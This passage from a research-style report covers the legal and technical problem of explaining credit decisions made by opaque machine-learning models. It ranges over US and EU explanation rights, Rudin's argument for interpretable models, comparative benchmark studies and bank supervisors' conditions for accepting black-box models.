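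Both methods assume that each factor has its own score. A model that combines 900 decision trees has no such scores, so the lender must estimate each factor's contribution with a feature attribution method such as SHAP. The notice can be no more accurate than that estimate.

#### The 2022 and 2023 circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that ECOA doesn't permit a lender to use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. A lender could not defend itself by saying that it didn't understand its own methods. In an endnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". Lenders could still use opaque models, but they had to be able to show that their explanations were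 faithful.

A year later, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that a lender could not simply choose the closest reason on the sample form. If a model refused someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender believed that her profession predicted her income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as well, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. The CFPB thought specific reasons mattered more with complex models because they may use data that applicants would never expect a lender to have.

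Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day during a review of its guidance. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

Withdrawing the circulars has a limited legal effect because they were general statements of policy, which impose no legal requirements on lenders. The duty to give reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, and the commentary that requires accurate reasons is not on the list of withdrawn documents. A court could reach the CFPB's 2022 conclusion from those texts alone, and state attorneys general and banking regulators can also enforce federal consumer credit law. But the federal consumer regulator is no longer publicly committed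 to this reading, and in practice that may matter more to lenders than the legal status of the circulars.

The CFPB has since changed Regulation B itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule, effective 21 July 2026, that removes the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful for disadvantaging a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend it to. None of the main changes that Cooley lists concerns the notice. If anything, the changes make the notice more important, because an applicant who suspects discrimination now has fewer ways to challenge a model under the regulation.

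### When a credit score counts as a decision

EU law addresses the problem through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

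*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagreed for years over whether these articles add up to a right to explanation. The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble. Two judgments of the EU's highest court have now settled much of the dispute.

The earlier ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting, for example, whether someone will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong.

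SCHUFA gave OQ her score and a broad outline of its methods. It refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, saying these were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

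The German court saw that SCHUFA's argument could leave people like OQ with no one to explain their scores. On that argument, SCHUFA made no automated decisions, so it owed her no information about them. The bank made a decision but couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. So the German court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

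The Court of Justice set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. As for the effects, the German court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low. The Court therefore held that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

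Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects, so a scoring company acts unlawfully by producing such a score unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court thought only one provision of German data-protection law could supply an exception, and it seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court and did not order SCHUFA to reveal anything to OQ.

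According to a 2023 comment on Verfassungsblog, it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. This makes the ruling somewhat fragile, because the same score could be a decision when one bank follows it almost automatically and only information when another bank weighs it against a long interview. The scoring company doesn't control how banks use the score and may not know.

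### What the company has to explain

The second case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) found that she couldn't afford it. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, claiming that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret.

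D&B had sent CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that telling her so little broke the GDPR. The ruling became final, but D&B gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, so CK sued to have it enforced.

The Vienna administrative court asked an expert what D&B would have to hand over. These items included the personal data D&B had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert said D&B should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

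The court had good reason to want a check, because the information D&B gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment that went to the operator treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Court of Justice ruled that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, even if the calculation is complex. She must be able to understand which of her data it used and, if the score she received differed from the one behind the refusal, why the two differed.

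#### Why disclosing the algorithm is not enough

The judges held that D&B could not comply by sending CK "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise or intelligible. The right is meant to let a person give her view of a decision and contest it, which she can't do effectively unless she understands the reasons for it. A formula she can't read doesn't explain those reasons, and neither would a printout of all 900 of a bank's decision trees.

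The Court suggested a simpler option, which was that the Austrian court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation wouldn't always help her plan a new application, because the expert's examples of relevant data included date of birth and sex, which she could not easily change. But if she learned that the operator would have accepted a man with an otherwise identical file, she would have strong grounds for a complaint.

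A counterfactual explains rather little of the "procedure and principles", though. CK would learn from it where D&B drew the line but not why. Many different changes would usually have reversed a refusal. The company would presumably choose which to mention, and the Court did not say how it should choose.

#### Trade secrets

Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded the right of access whenever it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that this is incompatible with the GDPR, because EU law requires the two interests to be balanced in each case. A company that believes the information is secret must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information contains other people's personal data, as the expert's list of comparison scores might.

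This arrangement deals with secrecy better than with opacity, because a judge can read a confidential formula and decide whether CK should see it, but reading an opaque model in private won't make it intelligible to her. The arrangement also offers some protection against false explanations. CK can't tell from one page of plain language whether D&B has described its process truthfully, but an authority with the formula, the data and its own experts can test the description. Data-protection authorities can demand any information they need for this. But someone has to complain first, and most people won't receive information as obviously inconsistent as CK's.

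### Three EU rights to an explanation

Two newer laws also give people in the EU a right to an explanation. Article 18 of Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit covers assessments of whether a consumer can repay, and the directive requires member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain AI systems classed as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

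| Law | When the right arises | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. In most cases she can also have a human intervene, give her view and contest the decision |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18 | A lender's assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision |
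| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation takes a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The main difference between the rights is how much a human can be involved before they stop applying. Suppose a bank's own model scores an applicant, and a loan officer considers the score along with other evidence before refusing the loan. The GDPR right probably doesn't apply, because the decision isn't solely automated. The consumer credit right does apply, because it only requires that the assessment involved automated processing. It is also the only one of the three written specifically for borrowers, and it lets them ask for a review of the decision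 as well as an explanation.

The directive protects only people borrowing for private purposes, so someone who wanted a loan for a business van couldn't rely on it, although the GDPR could still protect her. The directive also excludes mortgages and loans above €100,000.

Article 86 covers more fields, including employment and education as well as credit. But it gives no right to have the decision reviewed, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Because of the directive, it will probably add little for most consumer loans. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as Article 86's starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems of this kind to as late as December 2027. Those requirements are in a different chapter from Article 86, so the right's starting date is harder to determine than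 theirs.

### Legal reasons and model explanations

A deeper objection to all these rights is that a reason in law and an explanation of a model are different kinds of thing. A legal reason is supposed to justify a decision. If an official refuses a permit because the building would block a fire exit, the applicant can argue that it wouldn't, or that the rule doesn't cover her building, and the official should apply the same rule to the next applicant. A feature attribution only shows that an input raised or lowered the model's output. It might accurately show that an applicant's postcode added three points to her estimated risk without showing that the lender was entitled to consider her postcode.

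In a US credit notice, a lender can cite the age of an applicant's car without explaining why an old car should count against the applicant. Vredenburgh would call such a notice an incomplete explanation, because it leaves out the justification that an outsider needs to object.

Some philosophers doubt that there should be a general right to an explanation. According to a summary in MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg accept in "No right to an explanation" that explanations sometimes serve important purposes, but argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their argument would fit an applicant who suspects that a lender treats women worse, since she may learn more from its refusal rates for men and women than from an explanation of her own case. If her file contains a mistake, a right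 to see and correct it might be enough.

Even if a model explanation doesn't justify a decision, defenders can argue that people need it to identify what the lender has to justify. German data-protection law, for example, forbids companies to base a credit score solely on address data. A person can't invoke that rule unless she can find out what data went into her score, and a factual account of the inputs is enough for that. Once she knows that her address counted, a human at the lender can be made to defend its use. Refusal rates by group don't help her do this, and a right to correct her file doesn't help if her address is accurate.

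Seth Lazar argues, in a paper that MINT Research summarises, that people must be able to know about and challenge power that governs them, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. On this view, a lender would owe the public an account of its model even if it had treated every applicant correctly.

The defenders' reply is convincing only if the factual account is faithful. If a lender cites an applicant's card balances when the model's decision actually depended on her address, she will contest the balances, and nobody will ask the lender to defend its use of her address. The CFPB said in 2022 that a lender can't use a model if it can't give accurate reasons for the decisions. Vredenburgh reaches a similar conclusion for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute things people are entitled to. She thinks the right to explanation forbids an opaque procedure that leaves people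 no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. She allows more abstract explanations where an institution is handing out benefits, but she treats credit in US law as an entitlement.

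## Using only models that people can follow

A lender with an opaque model has to work out the reasons for each refusal afterwards and may get them wrong. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should avoid this problem in serious decisions by using interpretable models, where the reasons are part of the model.

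### Rudin's argument

Rudin treats a post-hoc explanation as a second, simpler model that reproduces most of what the opaque one does. If the simple model matched the opaque one in every case, nobody would need the opaque one, and a bank could replace its 900 decision trees with the explanation. So any explanation simple enough to be useful must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether their own explanation is wrong.

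Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may give the wrong reasons for them. US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data. A model could therefore predict COMPAS scores partly from race even if COMPAS never used it.

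The first step of the argument works against a simple model that stands in for the whole opaque one, but a statement about a single case can be both short and exactly true. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her with $3,000 less debt, anyone with access to the model can check this by running it again. Rudin objects that such counterfactuals are less helpful, though not false, because there are usually several and the bank doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant.

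Rudin also has practical complaints about COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know that can't allow for it. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so these are partly complaints about secrecy.

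Even if all of this is true, an opaque model might still be worth using if it were much more accurate than one people can follow. Rudin's other main claim is that it often isn't, at least on tabular data (rows and columns of meaningful inputs such as age and income).

### What an interpretable model looks like

One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

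An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in under a minute. It minimises the share of past cases the list gets wrong, plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

A points score works differently. Rudin gives one for predicting arrest within three years of release from prison. People get points for longer arrest records and for any past arrest under a local ordinance. They get another point if they are 18 to 24, and lose one if they are 40 or over. The total gives the risk:

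| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with no earlier arrests scores 1, and a 45-year-old with the same record scores −1. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. An algorithm chose both the questions and the points, though the scoring system looks like one a probation officer might have written.

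A generalised additive model is more flexible, because each input can have its own curve. Suppose the bank that refused the van loan had used one. The model adds up a score for each input, and a total of s means that the chance of default is 1/(1 + e^−s). The figures are invented:

| | File as it stands (four months at address) | Corrected file (fourteen years) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.9 | −2.9 |
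| Card balances | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Time at address | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Income | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| Chance of default | 10.9% | 6.3% |

The corrected figure is below the bank's 9% limit, so she would get the loan. The loan officer can work this out by hand, because no other score depends on the address. With the 900 trees, the officer had to run the whole model again.

### Why a simple model might do as well

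Rudin's explanation starts from the fact that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 old loans. A neural network, a set of trees and a points score might each classify about 75% of them correctly while disagreeing about many individual borrowers. The bank can't tell from these records which model is best. The models that come close to the best accuracy form what Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one model simple enough to read.

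Rudin's theory is that a good simple model is likely, though not certain, to exist. Her evidence is that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. Finding the simple model may still be hard because the computer has to search a huge number of possible rules or point values.

If a lender has two equally accurate models that would refuse different people, its choice between them decides which of those people get loans, and accuracy can't justify that choice. Rudin sees having a choice as an advantage, because experts can pick the model they find easiest to understand. But an applicant whom only the chosen model refuses may object that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

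### What the comparisons have found

Researchers often compare credit models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The early evidence was mixed. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work from more than 15 years earlier by David Hand, who found that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. But in 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on credit data. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), they found that methods combining many models consistently raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05, which is a lot for a large lender.

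In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as the opaque ones on FICO's data.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from what counts as the simple model. Traditional credit scoring uses logistic regression, which normally gives each input a straight-line effect, while newer additive models can fit curves. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven additive models against five opaque ones on 20 datasets and found the additive models competitive.

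In a larger test in November 2026, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues ran a new additive model on 300 tabular datasets (*Rethinking GA2Ms*). It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into classes.

Their additive model also handled distribution shift better than LightGBM, a popular opaque method. For each of 22 datasets, they removed a region of the data before training and then tested on that region. The additive model's performance fell less on 18 of the datasets. Two datasets account for more than half of the average advantage, so its size is uncertain.

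The choice of interpretable method matters. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 of these methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone will default. A bank that tries one decision tree and finds it inaccurate has therefore learned little about how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model.

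#### Better opaque models

Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. The newest kind, the tabular foundation model, learns from huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. A bank then gives it past loans as examples and gets predictions without training it again. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The most recent foundation models, especially TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a TabPFN model averaged 0.854 across 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost, an established method that combines many decision trees.

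These models are opaque, although *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports some interpretable structure inside them. They are a problem for Rudin's argument because Baesens and colleagues found the largest gains on small samples and where defaults were rare. More models should fit about equally well when the sample is small. A foundation model seems to do better by using knowledge from other tables to choose among those models. An equally good simple model may still exist, but the bank's own data may not be enough to find it.

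### The cost of constraining a credit model

As a compromise, some lenders keep a model made of many decision trees but force some inputs to work in one direction only, so that, for example, a higher income can never raise the estimated risk. These rules are called monotonicity constraints.

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measured how much performance models lose under monotonicity constraints, using five public datasets and three software libraries. The losses below are averages across the libraries, relative to the unconstrained model. The Brier score is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, so a higher score is worse.

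| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Loss in AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

For the Polish companies, the constraints barely changed the ranking but made the probabilities much worse. That matters to a bank that uses the probabilities to set interest rates or capital.

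An average loss can also hide what happens to individual borrowers. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) used Lending Club loans to compare XGBoost with and without constraints. The constraints pulled everyone's estimated risk towards the average. They lowered the estimates more for people who went on to default than for people who repaid, which would explain why the constrained model did worse.

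Alonso-Robisco and colleagues concluded that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. Two of them, De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, sound more worried in a later article, *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*. They put the loss of accuracy "in the second decimal", but say the constraints could affect some groups more than others. The borrowers whose estimated risk rose included younger people with higher incomes.

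These studies don't measure what would be lost by adopting Rudin's proposal. A constrained model can still contain hundreds of trees, too many for anyone to follow from input to output. The constraints only rule out some kinds of strange behaviour. Rudin distinguishes such "lightly constrained" models from fully transparent ones.

### Images, text and long signals

Using only interpretable models probably reduces accuracy much more for images, free text and long recordings such as heart traces. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a scoring system that assigned points to pixels would be useless. Baesens and colleagues describe deep neural networks as the uncontested leaders in language and computer vision, and Rudin agrees that they brought major gains in vision.

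Rudin and her colleagues have tried to make neural networks more interpretable. While training to recognise birds, their network picks out parts of the training pictures as prototypes, such as the throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares a new picture with the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to decide on a species. The matches are part of the calculation, not an explanation produced afterwards. Rudin says these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on.

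But the network still measures similarity with features that people can't read. A birdwatcher can see which throat the network matched and how much the match counted, but not why it rated the two as similar. The AIM-NASH overlays have a similar limit.

Another approach is to turn the raw data into meaningful inputs before building a model. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records that included repair tickets in free text. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The team improved its predictions more by studying the results, correcting the data and building better inputs than by changing algorithms, and its most accurate models were simple. For long signals, she cites a study that reduced recordings of electrical activity across the brain to a few readable patterns linked to depression.

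This approach works when people know what to look for, but it is less promising if nobody has named the useful pattern in a scan.

### Rules that come near this view

Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter would forbid using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The EMA's general policy of preferring transparent models is close to the stricter rule.

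Either rule would depend on how hard the developer looked for an interpretable model, and a company that sells an opaque product has little reason to look hard. The regulator would also have to define "equally well", because a company could pass or fail depending on which measure it chose. On the Polish data, the constrained models lost only 2.4% on AUC but 14% to 16% on a measure focused on finding the rare bankruptcies.

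Under the *Model Management Standards* (2022) of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, a third-party model is not fit for purpose if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it. The standards define a model's complexity by how hard it is to understand, which depends on things like the number of inputs and how they interact. They also describe a model as having "economic intuition" if its variables and outputs make sense to experts, so that people can explain it and use it in decisions.

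The rule's strictness depends on what "fully understand" means. A bank with the supplier's code, data and test results might say that it understands a model of 900 trees. On that reading, the rule deals with secrecy and lack of expertise but not with the size of the model. A stricter reading would exclude most opaque models from outside suppliers.

The central bank doesn't seem to want banks to avoid AI altogether. According to The National's *UAE Central Bank issues new guidelines on the use of AI* (2026), the central bank's later guidelines tell financial institutions to adopt a governance framework suited to their size and complexity, and they make senior managers accountable for AI systems.

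### Objections

One objection is that an interpretable model can become too large to interpret. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes that rule lists, trees and additive models all get harder to follow as they grow. The model that Dimitriadis and colleagues built includes a term for every pair of inputs, so 40 inputs produce 780 pair terms as well as 40 single curves. They found that a version without the pair terms was less accurate, so some of the model's accuracy comes from the terms that make it hard to read.

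Developers can keep only the most useful pairs. Rudin prefers small models because people can hold only about seven things in mind, but she adds that a large model can still give each person a short, exact reason. If a lender has hundreds of rules and refuses anyone who meets one of them, a refused applicant needs to see only the rule they met, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of late accounts.

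That helps the applicant but not the supervisor, who has to review every rule. Still, a supervisor can examine a large additive model one chart at a time. At five minutes each, 820 charts would take about nine working days. Dimitriadis and colleagues noticed that some of their curves bent sharply where there were no data, a fault that a patient reviewer could catch. But nobody could keep all the charts in mind and predict how the whole model will behave.

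Another objection is that a readable model may still be unfair. A points score that counts past arrests doesn't use race as an input, but if the police stop one group more often, its members will tend to score higher. Rudin replies that people can find and argue about such problems more easily when they can see the inputs. That is fair, but seeing that the score counts arrests doesn't tell people whether more arrests reflect more crime or more police stops. To find that out, they need outside knowledge and figures on how the model treats different groups.

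The last objection is that people would lose the benefits of better opaque models, as in the breast-screening example. Rudin's stricter rule would still allow those models, because it applies only when an interpretable model is equally good. Her proposal is therefore milder than the title of her paper. Some bank supervisors would also accept opaque models that perform better, on conditions.

Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes decision that needed a fully opaque model. Her examples come mostly from criminal justice, credit, energy and medical risk scores, where the data usually fit in a table. In these fields it seems reasonable to make developers try several interpretable models first and publish the results. Rudin argues that this extra work costs less than a flawed model when the decisions are serious.

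## Conditional acceptance by bank supervisors

Rudin's stricter rule would determine when a bank may use an opaque model, but not how the bank should run it afterwards. Bank supervisors have thought more about the second question, and some now think other safeguards can make up for a missing explanation, as long as those safeguards get stronger as the stakes rise.

### Black boxes and bank capital

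Supervisors worried about opaque models long before banks had modern AI. In 2001, the Basel Committee, which writes the international capital rules, published *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach*, a consultation document that considered letting banks use their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the Committee warned that a black box that bank staff do not understand well "does not provide confidence over the rating process".

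The Committee had reason to be careful, because a bank saves money when its model underestimates risk. The rules require more capital for riskier loans, and capital is expensive. If nobody can explain why a model gives a low risk estimate, a supervisor can't easily tell whether the loans are safe or the model is wrong.

The Committee's later reforms, known as Basel III, limited how much a bank could gain from its models. They removed the most advanced modelling options for some kinds of risk and put floors under both the inputs and the results. Under the output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, scaled by risk) can't fall below 72.5% of the figure that the standard formulas give. Here is an invented bank that must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets:

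| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $8.0 billion | $640 million |
| Bank's own model, no floor | $4.5 billion | $360 million |
| Own model, 72.5% floor | $5.8 billion | $464 million |
| Own model, 85% floor | $6.8 billion | $544 million |

The floor works even if nobody can explain the model, because this bank will still hold $464 million however badly the model underestimates risk. But the floor can't help if the loans are much riskier than the standard formula assumes, and it doesn't help a borrower whom the model wrongly refuses.

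Banks have already begun using machine learning for this purpose. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank that has used it to calculate capital for credit risk. They also report a difficulty raised by Dutch regulators: the capital rules expect a model's results to be "plausible and intuitive", but an AI model sometimes gives an estimate that looks odd and turns out to be better than the traditional one. A supervisor who insists on intuitive results will therefore reject some of these better estimates as well as mistaken ones.

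### How the US guidance changed

From 2011 the main US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. Both rely on "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by independent experts with enough influence in the bank to get it changed.

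Under the old guidance, supervisors expected the staff who used a model to be able to question its assumptions when its outputs didn't seem to make sense. Supervisors also expected banks to review each model at least once a year, while under the new guidance the timing can vary with the model.

A 2021 booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners addressed opacity more directly. When it was hard to judge whether a model's design was sound, the booklet required a decision on whether the model was explainable enough for its use. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, rescinded the booklet too, and SR 26-2 has no equivalent passage.

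SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and other agencies, still calls for validators to review a model's design. It says that evaluating the theory behind a model may be important in some cases, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. This concession is sensible because a model made of 900 decision trees has no economic theory of default to evaluate, so a validator might have had little to write under the old approach.

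Benchmarking means comparing a model's outputs with those of another model. If an opaque model and a points score agree about 9,000 of 10,000 applicants, the comparison is reassuring about those 9,000. The opaque model can only do better than the points score on the other 1,000, and the comparison doesn't show which model is right about them. To find out, the bank must wait to see who repays, and it will never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

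In the biggest change, the agencies say that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

#### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because these models are new and changing fast. Banks are supposed to rely on their general risk management instead. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have done so.

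The OCC partly filled the gap on its own on 4 November, when it issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026). The OCC calls these systems "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The term covers the same technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence.

Under the framework's main principle, a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability among several factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI, along with how far the system acts on its own and whether anyone can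 reverse the decision. The framework sets no enforceable requirements.

### Why risk tiers are hard on opaque models

Supervisors generally want banks to sort their models into tiers by risk and examine the riskiest most closely. A model's tier depends on what the bank uses it for, how many customers it could affect, and how complex it is. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) names lack of explainability as one of the things that make a model complex.

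Suppose a bank has two models for the same $2 billion of loans, one a points score and the other a set of 900 decision trees. The tree model gets a higher risk rating because it is harder to understand. Validators therefore ask for fuller documentation of its logic and a closer look at whether its assumptions make sense, which the bank is least able to provide. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this somewhat ironic, since the guidelines make explainability most important for models that lack it.

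A bank should worry more about a model that nobody understands, so giving such a model a higher risk rating isn't obviously a mistake. The problem comes from responding to that rating only with demands that the bank understand the model better. If a high rating instead led to more testing or a smaller permitted portfolio, the bank could comply, and the rating would still serve its purpose.

The OCC's framework avoids some of the difficulty by suggesting that banks may classify systems by their consequences instead of their technical sophistication. In July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, similarly called for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). This helps a bank that wants to draft emails with an opaque model, but not one that wants to use it for lending, which remains a high-risk use of a model the bank cannot fully explain.

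### The Financial Stability Institute's waiver

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a way to deal with that case. Their paper gives their own views rather than official policy, but it describes in detail what conditional acceptance could involve.

For important decisions, supervisors could require either an inherently explainable model or an opaque one with good enough explanation methods. An opaque model would probably need several methods, because a single one may not be informative enough. A developer who chose a complex model over a simpler one would have to justify that choice, for example by comparing the two under scenarios with very different inputs.

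If the complex model still fell short of the supervisor's explainability standard, the bank could get a waiver. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler, more traditional models, and the gap in explainability would have to be limited. The supervisor would also consider how risky the use was.

The waiver would come with safeguards:

- Frequent tests of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, some of them by outsiders, together with continuous monitoring of its outputs.
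- Better data management, closer human oversight or other extra controls, to compensate for the missing explanation.
- Circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations.
- For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, readiness to withdraw the model as soon as a relevant flaw appears.

#### What the safeguards can catch

To test a model's stability, a tester might take 5,000 old loan applications, change each applicant's income by 1%, and count how many decisions flip. If 400 flip, the model is reacting to differences that shouldn't matter. A low count is weaker evidence, because a model that rejected every applicant would produce no flips at all.

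A circuit breaker stops a model when a measurement crosses a set limit. For example, a bank could stop its model whenever the approval rate, normally about 60%, went above 75% in a day. That would catch a broken data feed within hours. It wouldn't catch a model that approved the usual number of people but chose the wrong ones. Defaults would eventually reveal that problem, but borrowers often take a year or two to default. The bank also needs a fallback, such as its old scorecard, that it has kept up to date. Otherwise it would have to stop lending whenever it stopped the model.

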